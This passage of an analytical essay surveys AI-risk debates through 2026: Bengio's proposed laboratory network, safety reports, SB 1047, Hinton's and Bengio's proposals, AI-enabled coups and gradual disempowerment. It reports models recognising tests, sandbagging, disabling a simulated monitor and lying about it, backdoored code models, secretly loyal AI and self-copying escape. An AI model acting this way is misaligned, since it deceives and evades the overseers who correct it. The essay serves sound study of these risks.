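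The progress of open models by 2026 makes Bengio's worry more pressing and his remedy harder to carry out. If open models are only months behind, a dangerous ability that appears in a closed model may soon be available to anyone, and safeguards on the closed model delay access only until then. But a US regulator cannot stop a Chinese company from publishing its weights. Unless the main AI powers agree on a limit, a national ban would mostly change whose models people download. Hinton once called for a ban on releasing large models, comparing their release to selling nuclear weapons at an electronics shop, but said in the same speech that nobody could slow AI's spread any longer (Balakrishnan and McIntyre, in *AI can’t be slowed down, Hinton says*).

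### Bengio's network of laboratories

Bengio took the complaint about concentrated power seriously, conceding in his *Journal of Democracy* essay that licences and limits on open release could give whoever controls the few permitted laboratories "dangerously excessive power". In his December statement, he called concentration of power a "common risk factor" behind the threats to democracy, because a single very capable AI could wield great power, and so could an organization that managed to control one. On this view, an AI takeover is an extreme case of concentrated power, held by the AI itself.

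He therefore proposed a network of nonprofit laboratories in several democracies, funded mostly by governments but independent of them. The laboratories would build safe AI systems to defend people against rogue ones, and share their progress with one another. Their rules would forbid using AI for military or economic dominance. An umbrella organization would set safety standards and might pool computers and funds. In the December version, the governing board would include independent academics, civil society groups and representatives of other countries. The laboratories would keep their defensive methods secret so that attackers could not study them, but would share safe discoveries in fields such as medicine.

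Having several laboratories is meant to avoid a single point of failure. If each has a 5% chance of losing control of its AI or falling into the hands of a would-be dictator, and only one has a leading system, there is a 5% chance that nobody can oppose the result. With five such laboratories that fail independently, the chance that all five fail drops to about three in ten million, but the chance that at least one fails rises to 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Five laboratories are therefore safer than one only if the remaining laboratories can contain the one that fails.

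The five laboratories might also fail together, because laboratories that share their methods can share a hidden flaw. A training technique that produces a misaligned system in one could do the same in all five. Bengio admitted that nobody knows how to build an AI that is guaranteed to be safe, so the laboratories would have to solve that problem before they could rely on their own systems to defend against misaligned AI. In his statement he warned that without progress on control, the effort must not start an AI race.

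Secrecy would also prevent outsiders from checking most of the work, though independent scrutiny was what the signatories of the openness statement wanted most. Bengio would rely on the governing board instead, and its members would need enough expertise and access to notice when a laboratory misled them.

He also saw that government money might come with conditions. Ministers could want to use the systems against other countries or their own political opponents, and the laboratories would work closely with national security agencies. Bengio proposed that the democracies negotiate the funding together and rule out such uses. This would restrain a single government that misbehaved, but it would do less if several decided that a rival outside the network was the greater threat. Countries such as China would have little reason to believe that a secret programme run by other governments was purely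 defensive. Bengio wanted to share some safety methods with them and link the network to an institution such as the United Nations, but he did not explain how outside countries could verify what the laboratories were doing.

Finally, the network would not take anything away from the companies. Public laboratories would need systems at least as strong as the strongest ones to defend people against them, so they would have to match the companies' computers and salaries every year. Bengio compared the necessary investment to the space programme. By December 2026, the strongest publicly available models still belonged to three companies, which also had stronger unreleased models.

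## Joint papers, official reports and a vetoed law, 2024 to early 2026

Most of the 2023 warnings came from individuals or open letters. Over the next two years, the same researchers tried to put their concerns into forms that governments are used to acting on, starting with a scientific paper.

*Science* published *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, on 20 May 2024. Its 25 authors included Stuart Russell, Dawn Song of Berkeley and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who had died that March. Four worked at Chinese institutions: the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang and Lan Xue of Tsinghua University, and Qiqi Gao of the East China University of Political Science and Law.

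They described two ways in which people could lose control of AI. In the first, a system with the wrong goal avoids correction. It might win people's trust, raise money, and copy itself to servers around the world, as computer worms do. AI assistants already wrote a substantial share of the world's code, so a later system could plant security flaws in software and exploit them.

The second way can happen without AI plotting anything. If AI becomes faster and cheaper than human staff, a company or army that still pays people to check every decision may lose to one that doesn't. Competitors then hand more of their work to AI, until people can no longer take it back. Someone who agrees with LeCun that machines will not want power could still accept this argument, because it depends on competition between people.

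Bengio and colleagues also warned that AI "in the hands of a few powerful actors" could worsen global inequality and make mass manipulation and surveillance easier. But most of their remedies were for unsafe systems, and they proposed nothing to limit the size or influence of AI companies.

"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" estimated that only 1 to 3% of AI publications were about safety, and asked large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. That category included work on bias and on explaining models' decisions, so a company could get closer to a third by relabelling work it already did. A similar voluntary promise had also not lasted. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on the control of superintelligence, but it disbanded the team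 a few days before the paper appeared.

Another remedy was to require developers to write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system's risks are acceptable. Aviation and medical device companies already write them. People who disagree about the pace of AI can agree on this rule, because a developer can easily show that a weak system is safe, and the work grows only as systems become more capable. Bengio and colleagues wrote that tests can reveal a dangerous ability but cannot reliably rule one out. A developer might therefore be unable to write an honest safety case for a very capable model, and the rule would in effect ban it. They accepted this and wanted governments to be ready to halt development.

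### Chinese and Western scientists

Several of the co-authors had already met at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together scientists from China and the West. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) dates the first meeting, at Ditchley Park in England, to October 2023 and the second, in Beijing, to March 2024. At the Ditchley Park meeting, Russell said that developers who could not show their approach was safe "cannot build or deploy their systems. Full stop", according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*.

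In Beijing the scientists agreed on the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, under which no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, seek undue power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks, or mislead its makers about whether it could do any of these. They then presented the statement to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, an account published by the research nonprofit FAR.AI.

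The third meeting, in Venice in September 2024, dealt with how to enforce such a list. The *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* proposed that developers demonstrate to their own country's authorities that their systems would not cross the lines. An international body could later set common standards, and countries could bar products that failed to meet them from their markets. Hinton and Yao took part in a fourth meeting, on misalignment, in Shanghai in July 2025.

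The dialogues are good evidence that people outside the West also fear losing control of AI, and that this fear is not just an American company's marketing. They are weaker evidence that China and the United States would accept limits, since the people who signed could not bind either government. The red line on power also applies to AI systems that seek power, not to the people who own them. This was probably easier to agree on than a limit on owners, because every government would suffer if AI escaped control, while some would gain from controlling it themselves.

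### Bletchley and the International AI Safety Report

Britain had held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. There, 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union agreed on *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). It warns of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and of possible catastrophic harm. It doesn't mention extinction or the power of AI companies, and it commits the signatories to little beyond studying the risks together and cooperating on policy.

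The UK Government commissioned Bengio to chair a report on the science of AI safety. Although he was by then one of the best-known people warning of catastrophe, the report makes no policy recommendations. Its advisers included Hinton and Russell, but also Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who doubts many predictions of imminent superintelligence.

The first full edition of Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025) came out in January 2025 with contributions from 96 experts. They distinguished active loss of control, in which an AI system works against the people overseeing it, from passive loss of control, in which people don't check a system's decisions because they trust it too much or understand it too little. They agreed that AI systems at the time could not cause active loss of control.

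They also examined the mathematics behind the argument about instrumental goals. Some models suggest that most of the goals a capable system might learn would give it a reason to escape supervision, since a supervisor could interfere with almost any goal. But some of the main models assume that training is equally likely to produce any of these goals. If eight of ten possible goals are dangerous and all ten are equally likely, the chance of a dangerous one is 80%. If training makes each of the two harmless goals 36 times as likely as each dangerous one, the chance falls to 10%. Nobody knows the real probabilities, so the mathematics shows how a system could become dangerous but not how likely that is.

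More evidence was available by the second edition, in February 2026. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes models that recognized when they were being tested, and models that scored worse than usual on tests after being told that a high score would restrict their use. In one experiment, a model told to reach its goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated monitoring system and then made false statements about it. These results came from laboratories, and an instruction like that encourages bad behaviour. They still matter, because a safety test is less reliable if the model can tell that it is being tested.

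The contributors again concluded that current systems could not cause a loss of control, partly because AI agents failed at long tasks. This part aged quickly. They reported that agents could reliably do some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, and that the length of task agents could manage had doubled about every seven months since 2019. On that trend, the length after m months would be

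30 × 2^(m/7) minutes

which reaches eight hours after 28 months, in the middle of 2028. By late 2026, agents were often finishing software jobs that take a skilled person a day or more. "Often" is a lower standard than "reliably", so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but progress was at least not slower than the trend. The attack on Hugging Face that July also showed that agents could break out of a test and do harm outside the laboratory.

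The two editions differ more on concentrated power. In 2025 Bengio and the other contributors gave market concentration its own section. Developing a leading model could cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and three companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, controlled 67% of the cloud computing market. Large companies have the advantage in data that Bengio had described in 2017, and they can also spread their costs over more customers. When a government helps a smaller rival grow, a larger company often buys it. The contributors concluded that a few companies would probably dominate decisions about AI, and that companies or governments could use it for manipulation and censorship.

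The 2026 edition has no such section. Its contributors had narrowed their scope to risks from the most advanced systems, and they discussed the small number of leading models mainly as a technical weakness, since one flaw could affect hospitals, banks and schools at once. In a foreword, India's technology minister nevertheless lists concentration of power among the subjects the report covers. The section's absence is a little surprising, because two members of the writing group, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, had written about how a few people could use AI to seize power. Someone who read only this second edition could easily conclude that experts worry much more about AI systems than about the people who own them.

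Neither edition settles how likely a loss of control is. The 2025 contributors wrote that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major", and recorded that some experts thought loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it unlikely but serious enough to consider. The 2026 edition also attributed the disagreement to differing views about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will use them. This explanation is more useful than an average would be, because researchers can investigate each of the three. But neither edition gives the share of experts who hold each view, so a minister cannot tell whether the sceptics are a small minority or half the field.

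The United States had a representative on the panel in 2025 but not in 2026. Bengio confirmed that the United States had commented on drafts and then declined to back the final version. He gave no reason, and may not have known one. The science does not depend on US support, but a shared account of the risks is less useful without the backing of the country that has most of the leading companies.

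### California's SB 1047

In 2024 California nearly enacted SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that addressed these warnings. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ calculations. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, protect their models from theft, hire outside auditors and take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or damage of at least $500 million. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported that they would also have needed to be able to turn off the models they directly controlled. The bill also addressed concentrated power by proposing a public computing cluster that would give universities and start-ups an alternative to the large companies' machines.

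Hinton and Bengio supported the bill. In an August letter with Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig, they called it the "bare minimum" for effective regulation. LeCun thought the bill was based on an illusory danger and would hurt start-ups and open models. Ng repeated his argument that governments should regulate uses of AI rather than the technology.

The most influential opponent was probably Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist known for ImageNet, the image collection that helped start the deep learning boom. Li wrote in *Fortune* that the bill would punish developers for what other people did with their models and discourage them from sharing models, which would hurt university research. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House, cited Li when she opposed the bill. Li had also founded an AI start-up, but university researchers without companies shared her concern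 about access to models.

The worry about the off switch was weaker than the one about responsibility, because the bill did not require developers to turn off copies that other people had downloaded. But a developer could have been responsible for some modified versions of its model, so a company might have decided, on legal advice, that it was safest to release nothing.

Wiener weakened the bill in August on the industry's advice, removing a proposed new regulator and the penalty for perjury. The Assembly then passed it by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to Bustamante of the European Audiovisual Observatory. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, while Anthropic wrote after the changes that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. The opposition of most of the large companies is some evidence against Ng and LeCun's suggestion the year before that talk of extinction was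 a scheme to get regulation. The companies may have wanted only rules they could shape, but that explanation makes the suggestion harder to test.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, but he objected that the bill covered models based on their cost and computing power rather than the danger they posed. He argued that small specialized models might be as dangerous as large ones, so the law could create a "false sense of security". It would also apply strict rules to large models even when they were used for trivial tasks.

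Newsom had a point about computing power, because developers had already begun to improve their models greatly by letting them calculate for longer when answering, which a limit on training does not count. But the fact that small models may also be dangerous is a reason to add them to the law, not to exempt the large ones. Newsom preferred testing each model's actual risk, but scientists in both camps agreed that the tests for this were immature.

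Newsom asked a group of experts, including Li, to advise the state. Their 2025 report on frontier AI mentioned loss of control, and that September he signed SB 53, a milder bill by Wiener. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) notes that the law includes loss of control among the "critical safety incidents" that developers must report. A loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone, although developers must separately report some cases in which a model deceives them to evade monitoring. Large developers must also publish their safety plans, and the law protects employees who report serious dangers. It doesn't require an off switch or outside audits.

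The warnings had mixed influence. Two of the most famous scientists in the field could not get the bill signed, partly because other famous scientists opposed it and the governor could choose whom to believe. But a year later, a California law named the danger they had warned about. In Europe, a code of practice for the EU's AI Act also called for developers to assess and reduce it.

### Hinton's Nobel speech and "maternal instincts"

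Hinton received the Nobel Prize in Physics on 10 December 2024 and used his short banquet speech to repeat both warnings. He said that authoritarian governments already used AI for mass surveillance, and that nobody knew whether people could stay in control of digital beings more intelligent than themselves. He added that if "companies motivated by short-term profits" created those beings, safety would not be the top priority. On this account, concentrated power increases the risk of misaligned AI, because the people with the power to build superintelligence have a reason to hurry.

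In August 2025, at a conference in Las Vegas, he argued that trying to keep superintelligent machines submissive would fail because they would be clever enough to get around any restriction. A mother and her baby were the only case he knew of in which a more intelligent being lets a less intelligent one control it. He proposed that developers give AI "maternal instincts", so that it cares about people even after it has surpassed them. Such a machine would not want the instinct removed, he said, just as few mothers would choose to stop caring about their children.

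He admitted that he did not know how to do this. Evolution produced maternal care over millions of years, and developers can't even reliably train a model not to cheat on a test. The last step of his argument also applies to bad goals, which a machine would protect as firmly as good ones, so developers would have to get the instinct right the first time.

Fei-Fei Li, who spoke at the same conference, said Hinton's proposal was the wrong way to frame the problem and wanted AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Her objection is serious, because a mother decides where her baby lives and what it eats, even if the baby can make her get up at night. People in the baby's position would be safe without being in charge. Hinton might answer that this is better than extinction and that people cannot have full control. LeCun replied that the proposal was a simplified version of his own plan to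 build systems that can only pursue the objectives people give them, within fixed limits such as submission to humans and empathy. Hinton and LeCun agreed on the aim and disagreed mainly about how hard it would be to achieve.

### Bengio's "Scientist AI"

Bengio preferred to build AI without desires of its own. In a February 2025 paper, he and his colleagues proposed "Scientist AI", a system that explains and predicts but does not act. One part would produce theories to explain the data, and another would use them to answer questions. In June he launched LawZero, a nonprofit with about $30 million in initial funding, to build it.

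He had admitted in 2023 that a simple program could turn a question-answering system into an agent. The new plan partly answers this by using Scientist AI as a guardrail for other companies' agents. Before an agent acts, the guardrail would estimate the chance of harm, and block the action if the chance was too high. It would consider every plausible theory, T, and not just the best one:

P(harm | action) = Σ P(T) × P(harm | action, T)

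Suppose an agent wants to change the settings of a power station. Under one theory, which has a 95% probability of being correct, the risk of an accident is 0.1%. Under another, which has a 5% probability, the risk is 40%. The change would fall within a 1% limit if the guardrail used only the more probable theory. But the combined estimate is 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.4, or about 2.1%, so the guardrail blocks the change.

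The system must first generate the second theory, which requires it to model the world about as well as the agent it is checking. Someone must also define harm and choose the limit. If that person is a would-be dictator, the guardrail might let the agent arrest judges but block it from warning them. A company may also not want a guardrail that slows its agents down if its competitors don't use one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* listed systems of this kind as a research direction, when companies had announced hundreds of billions of dollars of spending on data centres.

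### A call to prohibit superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it could be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed, as did political opponents such as Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Susan Rice, who had advised Presidents Obama and Biden. Signing was a considerable change for Hinton, who had thought a pause unrealistic in 2023.

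The 2023 pause letter had asked for six months, after which companies could have continued even if nobody had solved any of the problems. The new prohibition would last until its conditions were met. This puts the burden of proof on developers, as the *Science* paper had, and the second condition also gives the public a say.

But the statement doesn't specify who would decide whether the conditions had been met. Researchers disagreed about whether loss of control was plausible, so they were unlikely to agree soon that it was impossible, and the prohibition might last for decades. A supporter could accept that, since nobody is obliged to build superintelligence. Deciding where the prohibited work begins is harder, because companies would approach superintelligence through a series of ordinary improvements to useful products.

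Enforcement would also require inspectors with access to large data centres in every major country. An effective prohibition would stop any company or government from using superintelligence to dominate the others, but the inspectors would need considerable power. A state that evaded them could also gain the lead that the prohibition was meant to prevent. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, who had signed the extinction statement in 2023, did not sign this one.

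## How a few people could use AI to take power

No government or company today comes close to controlling the world. According to *Extreme power concentration*, an introduction from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns as much as 1%. Power is still very unequal, and almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections. But even a dictator depends on soldiers, officials and workers who can refuse to cooperate. From 2025, researchers worked out in detail what could happen if AI made those people unnecessary.

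Refusals protect a country partly because each person decides separately whether to obey. Suppose a plot needs 50 commanders, and each has a 90% chance of going along with it. If they decide independently, the chance that all 50 agree is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. If 50 copies of one AI system replace them and all respond in the same way, the chance is 90%. Real commanders watch one another and often join whichever side seems to be winning, so a human army is a weaker barrier than this calculation suggests. Identical copies can also protect the public, because if developers successfully train the system to refuse illegal orders, every copy will refuse them.

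### Loyal workforces, hidden loyalties and exclusive access

*AI-Enabled Coups* is the most detailed account of how a few people could use AI to take power. Davidson and colleagues consider AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and hacking. They think heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects are the most likely to attempt a coup, and that one could happen even in an established democracy.

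The simplest way to take power with AI is to build an AI workforce that openly obeys one person. This is most dangerous in the armed forces. Generals will be cautious about weapons that need no human operator, but fear of a rival could push them to adopt such weapons before the safeguards are ready, and a powerful head of state could insist on machines that put his or her commands first. A plotter would not need the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the other forces stayed out. Even without robot soldiers, a loyal AI workforce in the civil service could watch opponents, censor them and produce propaganda. Strikes would lose much of their force if AI could do the strikers' jobs. The new ruler could even replace the people who had supported the coup, and would then have fewer allies to keep happy than any previous dictator.

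A plotter could also make an AI secretly loyal, so that it appeared to serve the law and the public while advancing one person's interests. Davidson and colleagues think the greatest risk comes from the leaders of AI projects, especially those who have replaced their employees with AI. Such a leader could order the AI workforce to make the next generation of systems secretly loyal. Each generation would then do the same to the next, until an army bought systems that were secretly loyal to that leader.

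Some of this is already possible on a small scale. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a model to write safe code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when they gave it as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. A useful secret loyalty would be harder to build, since the model would have to judge for itself when acting would help its owner. Researchers have since detected such planted behaviour with fairly simple measurements of a model's internal activity, but it is unclear whether the method works on a model trained to escape detection.

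Passing a secret loyalty down through many generations of AI systems gives inspectors more chances to find it. If an audit of each generation has a 20% chance of exposing the loyalty, the loyalty has about a 33% chance of surviving five audits (0.8⁵) and an 11% chance of surviving ten. But this assumes that the audits are independent and equally effective. If each generation hides the loyalty better than the one before, or if secretly loyal AI systems help run the audits, more generations may add almost no protection.

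Exclusive access makes both kinds of loyalty easier to arrange. Only a few organizations build frontier AI, and once AI does most of the research, the leading project could pull far ahead of its rivals. Its chief executive or a government official might then cite security as a reason to restrict the strongest system to a small group. That group could hack an army's existing robots, have the AI search a constitution for weak points, or design weapons without employing engineers who might alert the press.

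Davidson and colleagues combine these dangers in a short story set in 2030. The US government merges its frontier AI work into one project and appoints Dr Nathan Reeves to run it. Reeves gradually replaces the researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He begins to fear that the Pentagon will misuse his technology, and his private AI adviser suggests making every future system secretly loyal to him. Outside inspectors find nothing, because the project is so far ahead of everyone else. The armed forces buy the project's drones, tanks and communications systems. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves has combat robots surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

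The story depends on a government giving one person control of the project, letting that person replace the staff, and buying the army's equipment from a single source. A government could make each of these decisions differently. Reeves starts with an understandable fear, so screening candidates for obvious ambition might not have kept him out.

### Safeguards and who could remove them

To address each of these openings, Davidson and colleagues recommend audits for secret loyalties, openness about what the strongest systems can do, monitoring of what AI systems do inside a company, and security strong enough to stop insiders from tampering with training. They also want government oversight and terms of service that the software itself enforces. These safeguards would be in addition to buying military AI from several suppliers.

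Many of these measures would also help against misaligned AI. An audit that can find a hidden loyalty to a chief executive has a fair chance of finding a hidden goal that nobody intended. Davidson and colleagues therefore suggest that people who are not worried about misalignment might still support slower development because they fear a coup.

Davidson and colleagues concede that the people with the most power to remove a safeguard are the ones it should restrain. They answer that no single person can remove some of the measures, and that even powerful leaders should want them now, while nobody knows who would win a struggle for power. When they announced the report on the forum LessWrong, one reader predicted that leaders who believed in the danger would instead put their own allies in charge of AI companies and race faster. The reply was that only one small group can win such a struggle,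 so any particular group will probably lose. That is a good reason for most politicians to cooperate, but it is less persuasive to the head of a government that already leads in AI.

Another reader proposed that companies train models from the start to resist anyone who tries to misuse them, and never produce a "helpful-only" version, one that obeys any request, even for internal testing. The reply called this plausible and suggested that companies could make such versions only for particular tests and then delete them. But a model trained to resist misuse may also resist engineers who are trying to correct its mistakes, and if its values turned out to be bad, people might be unable to change them. The two warnings conflict here because the ability to correct an AI is the main protection against misalignment, and a would-be dictator could use the same ability to make the AI loyal. Requiring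 several independent institutions to approve any change would reduce the conflict but not remove it, because they could still agree on a bad change or block a necessary one.

The readers also argued about whether a human dictator would be better than an AI takeover. If an AI takeover would destroy all the value of the future and a dictator would destroy 10% of it, then a 20% chance of an AI takeover would mean an expected loss of 20%. A dictator who ruled out an AI takeover would then be the better outcome, so preventing coups could do harm.

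The reply was that the two events are not alternatives, because a coup attempt would itself give misaligned AI systems an unusually good opportunity to take power. Someone attempting a coup has to trust AI systems with enormous power, and cannot easily use people to supervise them because most people oppose the plot. The calculation also depends on the 10% figure, which nobody knows how to estimate. The post announcing the report goes further, arguing that one person taking over the world might be even worse than AI doing so.

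### Losing influence without a coup

People could also lose power without anyone plotting to take it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, published three months before the coups report, Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four co-authors argued that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. These systems also need human work, so they have to keep people fed, educated and fairly content. Kulveit and colleagues think this need for human work is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

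US consumers account for about 70% of the country's spending, and about 60% of national income goes to workers. People in rich countries can reliably buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas earn money by supplying it, and because the customers earn money from useful work too. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, most people lose the income that gave businesses a reason to care what they wanted.

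Earlier machines replaced particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to others. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to be different because it could eventually do nearly all intellectual work, including any new jobs people might move to. Competition would also push companies to hand decisions to AI, as Bengio, Hinton and their co-authors had warned in *Science* in 2024. Employers pay taxes and follow safety rules for human staff but have few equivalent obligations for AI. People may also help bring about the change by no longer preparing for work they expect AI to take over. For example, a student who thinks AI will soon do most legal work has less reason to study law, and a law firm has less reason to train beginners.

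They distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Suppose the US economy grows tenfold while households' share of spending falls from 70% to 14%. Households can buy twice as much as before, so this might feel like prosperity, but they are relatively disempowered because businesses have much less reason to consider their wishes. The disempowerment becomes absolute if demand from data centres and automated factories raises the price of land and energy until people can no longer afford what they need.

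Governments might change in a similar way. When citizens strike or leave, a state funded mostly by taxes on AI companies would lose less revenue than one funded mostly by taxes on wages. Political scientists have long made this argument about countries that depend on oil revenue, many of which are autocracies. Norway is an encouraging exception, though it was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it still needs its people's work.

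Kulveit and colleagues argue that voters may not manage to pass laws to protect themselves while they still can, because changes in the economy also affect politics and culture. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend some of the profit on influencing politics and public opinion, which makes protective laws less likely and further profits easier to make. Rose Hadshar, who helped write the coups report, described one possible result in an interview with 80,000 Hours. In it, elections continue, and the candidate who offers the most generous material benefits wins. People accept this because they are getting richer, while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy, investment and much of what the public believes.

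In Hadshar's version, a small group gains the power that everyone else loses. Kulveit and colleagues also consider a version in which even the owners lose power, because the work becomes too fast and complicated for anyone to oversee and AI systems make most of the decisions. Audits for secret loyalties would not prevent either outcome, since every system might be doing what its owner had asked. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think that aligning each AI with its owner's intentions is not enough, and they admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

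This argument is harder to test than the one about coups because it has no decisive event, and each stage could look like ordinary economic growth. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such accounts, points out that they assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. But mass unemployment could cause unrest or a collapse in the sales that pay for new data centres, and either might slow AI progress long enough for governments to respond. Gradual change also leaves more time than a coup would for experiments with taxes and shared ownership. Still, Kulveit and colleagues have identified a real gap in the usual reassurance that technology has always made people better off, because the owners of earlier machines still needed workers and the owners of AI may not.

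### Bengio, Amodei and Barak

In *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk*, Bengio (2025) treats concentrated power as one of three separate kinds of catastrophe that very capable AI could cause. Strong actors could use AI to concentrate power, weak actors could use it to create destructive chaos, and people could lose control of the AI itself. He argues that countries should recognize these risks as global and manage the technology as a global public good.

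The three dangers are hard to address with any single remedy, because restricting access to the strongest models reduces the first and increases the second. Bengio proposes international management, which would have to be strong enough to restrain the leading countries without becoming another centre of unchecked power.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Dario Amodei put the Chinese Communist Party first among those who might use AI to seize power, because China combines advanced AI with an autocratic government and an existing system of mass surveillance. Democracies that are competitive in AI came second, followed by non-democratic countries with large data centres, and then AI companies. He acknowledged that it was awkward to say this about AI companies as the head of one. These companies have the data centres, the most capable models, the expertise to use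 them, and daily contact with a huge number of users, whose opinions they might try to influence.

Amodei wanted democracies to have powerful AI so that they could defend themselves against autocracies, with strict limits on using it against their own citizens. This is a reasonable response to the danger he ranked first, but it increases the one he ranked second, because a government that has built powerful AI for defence can also use it against its own people. His ranking also suits Anthropic, which competes with Chinese companies and has sold its models to the US government. But an executive with only commercial motives would be unlikely to have included AI companies in the ranking.

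Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works on safety at OpenAI, replied to this way of thinking in *All Watched Over* in July 2026. Amodei had compared advanced AI to "a country of geniuses in a data center" in an earlier essay, and Barak asked who would rule that country, the company that owns the data centre or the AI itself. More capable models need more chips, data and electricity, so only a few organizations may be able to afford them, and those few might capture all the value. He worried that concentrated power, whether people or AI held it, could be the "default path".

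Barak did not think this was inevitable. In the 1960s, computers were huge machines that many on the American left associated with the military. Hobbyists in California imagined small, cheap ones that would give ordinary people more freedom, and their movement led to the Apple II and the personal computer. Barak wanted legislators and institutions to make a similar choice about AI, accepting some loss of efficiency and safety to preserve individual freedom. He pointed out that there were real Soviet spies in the McCarthy period and real terrorists when Edward Snowden exposed the National Security Agency's surveillance, but that people later decided these threats did not justify the loss of liberty.

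He also rejected the belief that the "good guys" must win and take charge. He argued that a centralized effort might never lead to a decentralized future, just as violent revolutions often produce authoritarian governments. His argument applies directly to OpenAI's founders, who wanted to prevent an AGI dictatorship and concluded that they needed an overwhelming hardware advantage.

Barak also answered the argument about markets. He wrote that an economy depends on what people value, and that people often value things, such as gold, because others do. They may therefore keep valuing one another's work and company even when machines are more capable. This could preserve some jobs, but customers would still need an income to pay for that work, which is what worries Kulveit and colleagues. The comparison with personal computers is also incomplete. Hobbyists succeeded because chips became small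 and cheap enough for a home, but Barak says the most capable AI is moving in the opposite direction. He gives good reasons to want power spread widely, but says little about how a country could spread it while the largest data centres keep growing.

### A 23% estimate

Unlike Bengio and Barak, who attached no probability to any of this, the pseudonymous author nonplus (2026) estimates a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that researchers solve the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. It comes from *Paths to extreme power concentration*, a November 2026 essay that also appeared in the newsletter of Forethought, the research organization where Hadshar works.

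Only one group can end up in control, so the chances of the different routes can be added together. Routes involving the leader of an AI company add up to about 8 percentage points, and all the others to about 15. Routes involving a head of government make up more than half of the total, or at least roughly 12 points. The two most likely routes are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI and the head of a democratic government joining forces with a leading AI company.

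Company leaders contribute less to the risk of a takeover because, nonplus argues, their own government can see when a company is becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it. A head of government already commands the police and the army, and an alliance between a company leader and the head of government would remove the company's main obstacle.

The ranking depends heavily on how well governments do this. Suppose, purely for illustration, that there is a 40% chance that some company leader gets into a position to seize power and tries, and a 20% chance that the government then fails to stop the attempt. The result is

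0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08

or 8%, the same as the essay's figure. If governments failed half the time instead, the result would be 20%. Company leaders would then be the larger danger, and with the other routes unchanged the total would rise from 23% to 35%.

The number could reasonably be higher or lower. The secret loyalties that Davidson and colleagues describe would be hard for a government to notice and therefore to stop, and the government may also depend on the company for its own defence. But governments can put great pressure on a company. In 2026, Anthropic and the US Department of War had a dispute over the limits that Anthropic set on military use of its models. Stead and Hobbs call this dispute a warning shot in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*.

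Hadshar wrote in *New 80k problem profile extreme power concentration* that researchers disagree about whether to worry more about heads of government or chief executives. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* tentatively favours a government-led project over a private one if the first AGI project might grow into a world government. Company boards were not designed to control political power and have not been tested at it, and a chief executive might outwit the board or conspire with it. A government project would at least start with institutions meant to restrain rulers. But it would also remove the separation between company and state that keeps the 8% figure low, and the story of Dr Reeves begins with such a project.

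The 23% is mostly guesswork, as its author makes clear. It has wide ranges around it and combines gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. Such a model can expose contradictions, such as estimates for separate routes that add up to more than the estimate for the whole. But it can't make the inputs more accurate, and there are no past cases of superintelligence to check them against. The figure is best read as one informed person's opinion that the danger is substantial but less likely than not.

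It is also conditional, so it is not the chance that a small group will actually take over. Someone who gives superintelligence a 50% chance of arriving this century, and alignment a 50% chance of being solved if it does, would calculate

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.23 ≈ 0.06

or about 6%. Someone who thinks alignment has only a 10% chance would get about 1%, but this is hardly reassuring, because the remaining cases include those in which AI systems escape everyone's control. The definition leaves out other bad outcomes as well. A ruling party with a thousand powerful members would not count, and neither would a gradual disempowerment that left no person in charge.

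### The case that AI spreads slowly

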